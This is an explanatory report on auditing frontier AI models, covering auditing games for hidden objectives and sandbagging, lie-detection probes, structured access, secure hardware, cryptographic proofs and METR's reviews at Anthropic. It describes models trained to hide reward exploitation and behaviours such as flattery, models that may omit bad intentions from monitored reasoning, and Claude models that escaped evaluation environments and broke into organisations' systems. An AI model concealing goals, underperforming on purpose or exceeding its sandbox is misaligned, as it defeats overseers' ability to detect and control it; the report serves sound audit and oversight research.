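In a 2025 auditing game run by Anthropic, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then tried to find the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API, the interface through which customers' software queries a model, did not.

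One failed team is thin evidence, since its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more. Anthropic later had AI agents replay the game, as Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Two kinds of tool were key to winning: software that interprets the model's internal signals, and a search of the training data by meaning. (Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so these rates may be too high.)

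AuditBench found less benefit from access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator had ten guesses to name the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having a second model write many fragments of text for the target model to continue. No tool that read or altered internal signals did as well. One tool that altered these signals to push models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

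The best tools used only the model's outputs, but they needed more than a public chat window because the investigator had to control the exact text that the model continued. A developer could allow this without revealing the model's weights, but it might hesitate because these tools can draw out traces of the training data. The tools also helped least on the models that were hardest to audit, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

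Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal signals gave the agent no advantage over reading the conversation alone. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools might be more useful for detecting deliberate deception. But deception is hard to detect even with deeper access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors looking for models that hid their abilities correctly classified one of five models when they could not train them and two of five when they could.

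### Measuring what access is worth

These studies compare tools, but a firm negotiating with an auditor also needs to know whether something less sensitive could replace the access it wants to withhold. Goyal and colleagues propose a way to find out in seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should measure.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor measures it.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that turns what the auditor sees into an answer.
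4. List the auditor's resources and the amounts to test.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw curves joining the combinations that score equally well.

Goyal and colleagues varied the number of queries, the computing power, measured by the size of the probe, and the level of access to the model's internals. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.

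| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Average error |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | AUROC |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | AUROC |

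A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loans to approve or reject. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap in this study is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, the gap is 10 percentage points.

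A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

This is expected because the gap is in the model's outputs. In the lender example, an auditor who tests 50 applicants from each group gets an estimate with a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the standard error falls to about 1 point. The auditor mainly needs more applicants, and a lender can supply them without revealing its formula.

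### Manipulated answers

A dishonest firm could answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. For example, the auditor might submit an application that the model would reject, and the firm could return the approval the model gave to a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues simulated this by choosing a nearby input for which the model made the opposite prediction, usually with similar confidence.

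A probe given only the final answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries, because the false answers were as plausible as the true ones. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, nearest the input, added 0.05. With all of this access, the average AUROC was about 0.69, which is still unreliable, though that average includes probes that were very small or had very few queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

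The score of 0.50 applies to this kind of probe, not to every audit without access to internals. An auditor who could also use the firm's public product anonymously could send the same query through both the audit and the product, then compare the answers. An auditor who ran the model on a computer the firm couldn't tamper with would not need to detect swapped answers. The firm could allow either check without revealing the model's hidden layers.

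### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which a user asks whether a statement is true. The model has instructions, hidden from the probe, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. In one example, Llama was told to deceive and replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional dish. The table gives AUROC for the largest probe, averaged across the four language models.

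| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The second auditor still needed word probabilities, which are a form of grey-box access. An auditor with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Access to five more layers added only about 0.01, so a firm could reasonably ask why an auditor needed them for this task.

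A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. One that scores 0.99 might catch 95 percent of lies and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it catches 95 of them and also flags 495 honest replies, so only about one flag in six is correct.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With all the data and full access, they averaged 0.67 on these, compared with 0.99 on familiar kinds. In one test, a user who said they wanted to build a weapon asked a multiple-choice question, and the model chose a different answer from the one it normally gave. The probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. For both models, scores on that test were highest with word probabilities and fell when the probes had access to hidden layers, perhaps because they had learned details specific to their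 training examples. The poor results on this test are a serious weakness for safety audits, because a model that hides dangerous knowledge during an audit might lie in much the same way.

### Exchange rates

The curves in the seventh step show how much of one resource makes up for the loss of another. In the lie-detection table, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no word probabilities scores 0.86, and one with 1,000 transcripts and word probabilities scores 0.87. At that level of quality, a firm that withheld word probabilities could make up for this by giving the auditor roughly three times as many transcripts. On average, 30 times as many transcripts did not quite make up for losing access to a hidden layer.

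The rate also varied between models. For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.86) were slightly better than 100 with one hidden layer (0.85). For Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.88) were far worse than 100 with a hidden layer (0.98). Measuring a model's rate requires access at every level, so an auditor cannot measure it for a model the firm keeps closed. The firm could measure it, or the two sides could rely on results from open-weight models and accept that these might not apply to the closed model.

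Extra queries are a good substitute for access to a model's internals when the auditor can trust that the answers are genuine and the claim is about average behavior, such as a hiring tool's selection rates or the share of dangerous requests a chatbot refuses. They are a poor substitute when the failure is very rare. In the manipulation experiment, no number of queries would be enough, because the auditor saw only final answers and had no other way to check them.

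Queries can leak secrets too. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used API access to extract training data and to train rival models. A firm that offered three million queries in place of one hidden layer might increase its risk. Letting auditors inspect the layer on the firm's own computers could be safer. A firm that only wants to protect a secret should be willing to offer some substitute that works, and offering unlimited queries concedes little if they cannot settle the claim.

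These rates are a first estimate. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and were trained on artificial data, and the language models were open-weight models well below the current frontier. The probes were simple, so a better method might get more from the same access. Goyal and colleagues measured computing power only by the size of a probe, which leaves out the kind of help Anthropic got from running many agents at once. They also did not let auditors train the language models further, and they did not test the value of documents, logs and interviews with staff.

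### Claims the model cannot settle

To check claims about what a company did, an auditor needs outside-the-box access, even if it can also inspect the model's internals. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists records that a company's own auditors could use, and an outside auditor would need much the same ones.

| Claim | Why the model is not enough | What the auditor needs |
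|---|---|---|
| The model on sale is the one that passed the safety tests | The auditor may have a different copy | Digital fingerprints of both versions |
| The developer filtered harmful material out of the training data | A model can refuse to repeat what it learned, or fail to recall it | Records of the data's sources and filtering, and samples |
| The company did not release the model over unresolved safety objections | The weights contain no record of the decision | Release documents, recorded dissent and interviews |
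| The company fixed the cause of an earlier incident | Good behaviour now does not show what went wrong | Incident reports and the history of changes |

Investigating an accident can require records from several companies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be tampering with the model's training data or with a document the assistant consults, hidden instructions in a message, an update to the model, or weak controls on transactions.

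The financial firm can use the logs and documents to reconstruct what the assistant read and did, but it cannot inspect the training data. The model's developer can check whether the training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with access only to outputs has to infer the cause by questioning the assistant. If the developer has updated the model since the accident, the regulator may be questioning a different model.

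A firm has a stronger secrecy argument for limiting who sees its data-filtering records than for limiting who sees the notes of a release meeting, because it could black out any technical passages in the notes. When an auditor compares digital fingerprints to check whether two models are identical, the auditor should watch the firm compute both, since a dishonest firm could submit the same one twice. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the model, so a firm that refuses this comparison needs a reason other than trade secrecy.

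## How can evaluators get access to frontier models without leaking secrets?

An auditor who studies a model's weights or training records may learn a great deal that a rival could use. Structured access lets the auditor use the model or its records under technical and contractual limits, usually on the developer's own computers, so the developer doesn't have to hand them over.

The AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed structured access in 2022, mainly with ordinary users in mind. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control what people do with it. Under structured access, people instead use the model through a service that limits what they can do and stops them from copying or altering it. OpenAI already offered GPT-3 this way.

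Auditors need to do things that a developer would not let customers do, such as turning off the safety filters. Later designs, such as de facto white-box access, give auditors these abilities but keep the weights on the developer's servers. For instance, an auditor might send the server a program that checks the model's hidden layers for signs of lying. The server would run the program and return only a score for each reply.

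### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that they think match the standards in the code. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | What could leak |
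|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to versions with and without safety training, the model's written reasoning, a switch for the safety filters | Topics left out of the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, how well the filters work | At least 20 business days | Ways around the safeguards |
| AL2 | Word probabilities, further training on the auditor's own data | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days | The model's size and parts of its design |
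| AL3 | Hidden layers, full control over further training | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on which staff can use the model | More than 20 business days | Weights, and methods of choosing data |

AL1 is black-box access, but it gives an auditor much more than a public chatbot does. If a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, an auditor with AL1 can turn off the filters and query a version without safety training to find out whether the model is capable of explaining it.

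Word probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. In its last step, a model turns a hidden layer of d numbers into scores for perhaps 100,000 possible next words. Because all those scores come from only d numbers, someone with enough lists of scores can work out d, the model's width. Knowing the width is worth far less to a rival than having the weights. The developer can make the width harder to work out by adding a little noise to the probabilities or limiting the number of queries.

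In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying full white-box access on a closed model. No company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. These findings rely on public reports, so companies may have granted more in private. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" with existing safeguards.

Evaluators also often get too little time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, compared with the 20 business days in the code. Likely reasons for such a short period are that longer evaluations take up staff time and can delay a release. Secrecy is a weak reason, since an auditor can leak a training method after seeing it for one day.

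### What could go wrong with each kind of access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) look at the risks in more detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Google supported the paper, which draws on the views of 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates the risk from a kind of access as high when an attack would be much harder without that access. The table below pairs the highest-rated risks for each kind of access with safeguards from the paper.

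| What the evaluator can do | Highest-rated risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | High: finding ways around its safety controls. Medium: training a copy on its replies | Limited testing periods, logs of queries, an agreed process for reporting flaws |
| Read weights and hidden layers | High: theft or accidental exposure | Secure hardware, computers that block exports |
| Change weights | High: hidden backdoors, loss of safety training, access that outlasts the audit | Further training in an isolated environment, passwords that expire |
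| See system settings | Medium: leaked instructions that help an attacker | Least possible access, tools that detect data leaving |
| See training data | High: rebuilding the developer's methods, accidental exposure | Approval for each part of the data, results that hide individual records |
| See test results | High: accidental exposure of known weaknesses | Secure storage, a duty to report leaks |
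| Use connected tools | High: a backdoor that gives lasting access | Passwords that expire, a checklist for ending access |
| Use the computing infrastructure | High: stolen passwords, lasting access | Physical security keys, regular checks of who still has access |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's weights the most dangerous kind of access, but they list no safeguard against tampering. A developer could address much of that danger by giving the auditor a separate copy to alter and deleting it afterwards, so the auditor's changes could not reach customers.

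The ratings are expert judgements, and most of the incidents cited in the paper did not involve evaluators. In one that did involve outside researchers, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is a good reason not to hand out copies, but it is only weak evidence against letting researchers study a model on Meta's servers.

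### What the safeguards cost an audit

Developers can choose from many safeguards, but Hurel and colleagues say little about how each one affects audit quality. Some barely hinder auditors, while others can prevent them from finding a fault.

When auditors work on the company's hardware, the model is difficult to copy. But the company can also record their test questions, and could train its next model to answer them. Auditors can hold back some questions for a later test. The company also controls what its computers show, so auditors should confirm that the model they are testing is the one the company sells.

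A secure room protects documents and code that an auditor has to read. The main drawbacks are that auditors have to travel and lose the help of colleagues elsewhere. The room hinders auditors much more if it has no software tools, as in the terms Cybergenetics offered for inspecting its DNA program.

Supervising auditors discourages them from copying files, but employees may not admit to a problem while a manager is listening. Employees are more likely to speak openly if the company supervises only the auditor's use of files and leaves interviews private.

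With export checks, the company reviews everything the auditor wants to take away. This can stop code from leaving, but it also lets the company delay or remove evidence. If each check takes two business days and an auditor needs ten in sequence, waiting uses up all 20 days. The two sides could agree beforehand that simple results, such as counts and pass rates, can leave without a check.

Limits on working for rivals stop an auditor from carrying one company's methods to another. But few organisations can test frontier models. If five developers each insisted on an evaluator that worked for none of the others, they would need five evaluators, and none could compare the developers. Separate teams within one organisation would cost less, and companies that share a financial auditor often accept that arrangement.

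Delayed publication costs the audit little if the auditor announces the verdict immediately and holds back only the technical details.

### Evaluators are targets too

Even an honest evaluator can have secrets stolen. In August, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an account of two security incidents on its own systems.

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's software silently turned off the login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got METR's key to a developer's models by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 worth of model usage. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use the models heavily and the developer had provided access for free.

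In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models tried to guess passwords, trick staff and find weaknesses in METR's public websites. In the same period, METR had accidentally left a database of unpublished test results open to queries. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it included some data from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any private data.

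METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information to attackers. In March, this was partly because METR keeps sensitive material separate and the researcher had no access to it. In May, the separation failed because sensitive data had ended up in the wrong database. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public websites onto separate systems.

These incidents give developers reason to worry about leaks. They also show that one of the most useful safeguards is keeping sensitive data on the developers' own servers, where the flaw in METR's database could not have exposed it.

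Tests can also put other organisations at risk. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models working in outside evaluators' test environments reached the internet and broke into three organisations' systems. OpenAI has reported that its models went beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. An evaluator therefore needs a test environment that contains the model as well as protecting it from theft.

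### Slot machines

Gaming regulators have reviewed secret code for decades. In Nevada, a manufacturer must submit a slot machine's software for testing before casinos can use the machine. By law, the machine must pay back at least 75 percent of the money players bet over the long run.

Suppose a machine pays five times the bet on one play in 10 and 30 times the bet on one play in 100. The average payback is

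(1/10 × 5) + (1/100 × 30) = 0.8

or 80 percent. An inspector who can see these odds in the code gets the answer exactly. An outsider who could only play would need about 109,000 games to estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point. Once a machine is in a casino, inspectors can compare the digital fingerprint of its software with that of the approved version.

This review can establish that a game is random, pays what the law requires and has not changed since its approval, but not whether the game encourages people to gamble more than they can afford. An AI model is also much harder to review, because nobody can work out from its weights how often it will do something dangerous.

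The system has had a serious leak. Ronald Harris, who checked gaming software for Nevada's regulator, used his access to work out which numbers a keno game would draw. An accomplice won $100,000 with them in Atlantic City in 1995. Harris had also rigged slot machines to pay out when players put in coins in a particular order. Manufacturers kept submitting their code because they could not sell machines in Nevada without approval.

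### Huawei's evaluation centre

In 2010, the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where specialists could examine the code of the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff there had British security clearance. From 2014, a board led by a senior British cyber-security official oversaw the work and published a report each year.

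The centre found serious problems even though Huawei funded it. In 2019 the board reported several hundred vulnerabilities and gave only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. It attributed the problems to poor engineering, and British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

For years, the centre also struggled to confirm that the code it reviewed was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, which another program converts into the version that machines run. Huawei's conversion process did not reliably produce the same result twice, so a match was hard to prove. An AI auditor who reads training code faces a similar difficulty, and needs logs or fingerprints that connect the code to the model being sold.

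The centre could not establish what Huawei or the Chinese government might do later. In July 2020, Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The main reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to switch chips, and British officials doubted they could vouch for the resulting equipment.

### Inspection rooms in lawsuits

Companies that sue each other over patents often have to show their code to the other side's experts. Under the northern California model order that the court cited in *Pickett*, the experts read the code in a locked room on a computer with no internet connection. People who see the most sensitive technical material also cannot work on related patent applications for two years after the case ends.

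An expert in such a room can determine whether the code does what the lawsuit alleges. But much of what the expert finds may stay under seal, and the expert has no right to look for problems unrelated to the dispute.

Courts have used similar arrangements for AI training data. In the copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and the *Daily News*, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data on two virtual computers it controlled. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased their results from one of the computers. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the file names and folders that made it usable. The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested.

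A search like this can show that particular articles are in the data the company provides, but not that the company has provided all its data. Working on a company's hardware also carries the risk that results will be erased, as they were here. An auditor could avoid losing them by having a neutral third party keep an encrypted backup.

### Secure hardware

Some technical methods let an auditor check a claim without seeing the secret. One uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how such hardware can support an "attestable audit", which runs a safety test on the model inside the protected area.

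The chip computes a fingerprint of the model and the test program when it loads them. After the test, it signs the fingerprint and the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This statement is called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature to confirm that the test was run on that model and that nobody changed the result, so the auditor never has to handle the weights.

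*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that this method slows an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, by only 2.9 percent when the chip handles 64 requests at once and 15.4 percent when it handles one. The method's main weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which holds the keys and writes the chip's basic software. An attacker may also be able to infer secrets from signs such as the chip's timing or power use.

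### A proof about secret training data

Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trust in a chip manufacturer. They let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data that went into it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use them in a protocol called ZkAudit:

1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of each training example and publishes the fingerprints. It can no longer change the data without anyone noticing.
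2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which the model will see the examples, so the developer cannot choose an order that would distort the result.
3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or from a public model. For each batch of examples, it produces a proof that it updated the weights correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs and a fingerprint of the final weights.
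5. A user sends a question in the form of a program, such as one that checks whether any training image resembles the user's own picture.
6. The developer runs the program in private. It publishes the answer, with a proof that the program ran on the data and weights behind the published fingerprints.
7. Anyone can check the proofs, which takes about 10 milliseconds each.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this with small models that classified images or recommended films. Training the image models in a form that allowed proofs lowered their accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. The team used cloud computing prices to estimate the cost of several audits.

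| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Where does a film rank among the recommendations, to within 5 percentage points? | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Does any of 1,020 training images resemble a given picture? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the developer had trained the model differently? | $8,456 |

The last audit costs so much because the developer has to prove two training runs. For the other questions, the developer also has to prove the original training run once, which cost at least $282. The maker of a small image model could therefore answer a copyright question for a few hundred dollars without showing anyone its images, so secrecy would be a poor excuse for refusing.

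A frontier developer could not do the same. Proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. At the slower rate, proving one pass through the study's 15,557 skin images would take a single machine about 59 days. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and train on far more data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as early work that still has to move beyond toy examples.

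### Proving which model answered

Proofs about running a finished model have advanced much further. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called them impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Song reports that it works on a model with 400 billion parameters.

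*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead of proving a model's answers as 70 to 95 times. If a safety test used $1,000 of computing, proving every answer might cost about $80,000. A developer could afford that for an important test, but not for every customer's question.

A developer could instead prove a random sample of its responses. Proving 1 percent of them, at about 100 times the cost of an ordinary response, would roughly double its computing bill. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 1,000 responses, the chance that none of them would be sampled is about 0.004 percent. The developer must not know which responses it will have to prove until after it has sent them.

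According to Song, another weakness of FlashProve is that it proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while companies serve customers with a faster kind of arithmetic that can give slightly different answers. Song's own system checks samples of the calculation that actually ran. But its default settings let a company skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the words, without failing the check. With stricter settings, the proof requires more computation.

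*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties do not want to trust anyone's hardware, secure hardware where they trust the manufacturer, and sampling where a system must handle a constant stream of requests. For a frontier developer today, secure hardware is the most practical choice for a large set of safety tests.

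### Was it the right question, and the only model?

A valid proof shows that a stated program ran on the data or model the developer committed to, but someone still has to choose the program. Suppose an illustrator asks whether a developer trained on her drawings, and the program looks only for near-identical images. It could correctly return "no" even if the data contain cropped or recoloured copies. ZkAudit also allows training to start from a public model, and the proof does not cover the images used to train that model.

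A proof about one model also can't rule out a second one. A developer could train one model on licensed images, prove everything about it, and train another on pirated images for its own staff to use. FlashProve would let customers verify which model answered them, but not what else the company was running. To look for a second model, an auditor would have to account for the company's chips and compare their use with its training logs.

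Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a company commits to a supposedly large model but fills much of it with zeros or other weights that take little work to compute. A proof that a response came from the committed weights would still be valid, even though the customer was paying for a much larger model than the one effectively running. An auditor with access to the weights could easily find the zeros.

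## What happened when evaluators were let inside AI companies?

A cryptographic proof can show which model a company tested, but not whether the company has judged the model's risks sensibly. To check that, an evaluator has to read internal documents and question staff. METR has done this at Anthropic since August 2025, and has since used non-public information from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Reading the unredacted version

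In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report concluding that there was a very low risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. It gave METR the full report and the version it planned to publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what else METR saw, including a critique by another Anthropic team, samples from earlier safety tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

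METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including some about the model's written reasoning, which people monitor for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone who had only the published report could not have asked that follow-up question.

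METR could not check everything. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for effective compute, an estimate of how much computing power a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same.

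Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which were small and each marked in the text. They covered how Anthropic filters data, trains models and changes them between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that competitors could plausibly benefit from these details and that the public would gain little from them. Of the redacted material, only the effective-compute estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 mattered to METR's conclusions. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in general terms what it had removed.

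Anthropic could review METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic made no changes. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low, but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic thus accepted a confidential inspection and a published verdict, and readers got an outside opinion on whether the redactions were fair.

### When there is nothing to redact

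METR continued these reviews in 2026. For Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five non-public passages. It wrote two reviews, one of the February 11 version and one of the March 3 revision.

METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, from February 2026. METR (2026) found that the report's section on the risks of AI automating Anthropic's research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

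Anthropic's section on risks from automated R&D contained no specific redactions for METR to judge. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Because a company can keep evidence secret by omitting it from a report, the number of redactions is a poor measure of how much the company is withholding.

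In February 2026 METR also began a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

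Four direct competitors therefore shared an evaluator, METR, whereas clients of banks and accounting firms often try to avoid sharing a firm with their competitors. The AI companies may trust METR to keep their secrets from one another, or they may have had few other evaluators to choose from. Either way, an AI company will find it harder to argue that competition rules out inspection by an evaluator that also works with its rivals.

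### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its next study, METR asked whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and by how much. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for analysing data.

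Anthropic gave METR a great deal of outside-the-box access: test scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures for computing power and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. METR could not search freely for records that Anthropic had not offered.

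Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fit the data about equally well.

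When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its figures showed, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR tentatively guessed that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI, and AI adds the other 0.8. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI adds about 0.24. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

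The public evidence therefore fits both a slight speed-up and a near tripling. METR estimated a factor of about two, partly because of evidence it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

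METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The comparison below sets the kinds of evidence METR had to withhold, as Bot Mutiny describes them, beside related findings it published.

| Question | What METR could publish | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the earlier pace, with the benchmark analysis | Key intermediate measures |
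| Where does the improvement come from? | Faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and AI probably is | Estimates of algorithmic progress, the gains from better methods |
| What could slow it down? | No clear bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks |
| What will happen next? | Staff see "signs of life" in AI doing important research by itself | Details of forecasts |

A rival could use much of what is in the last column. If it learned that most of Anthropic's gains came from one stage of training, it could move its own researchers to that stage. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

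METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, but the redactions kept the public from hearing their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see the full report. Congress could then ask other experts to read the evidence in confidence.

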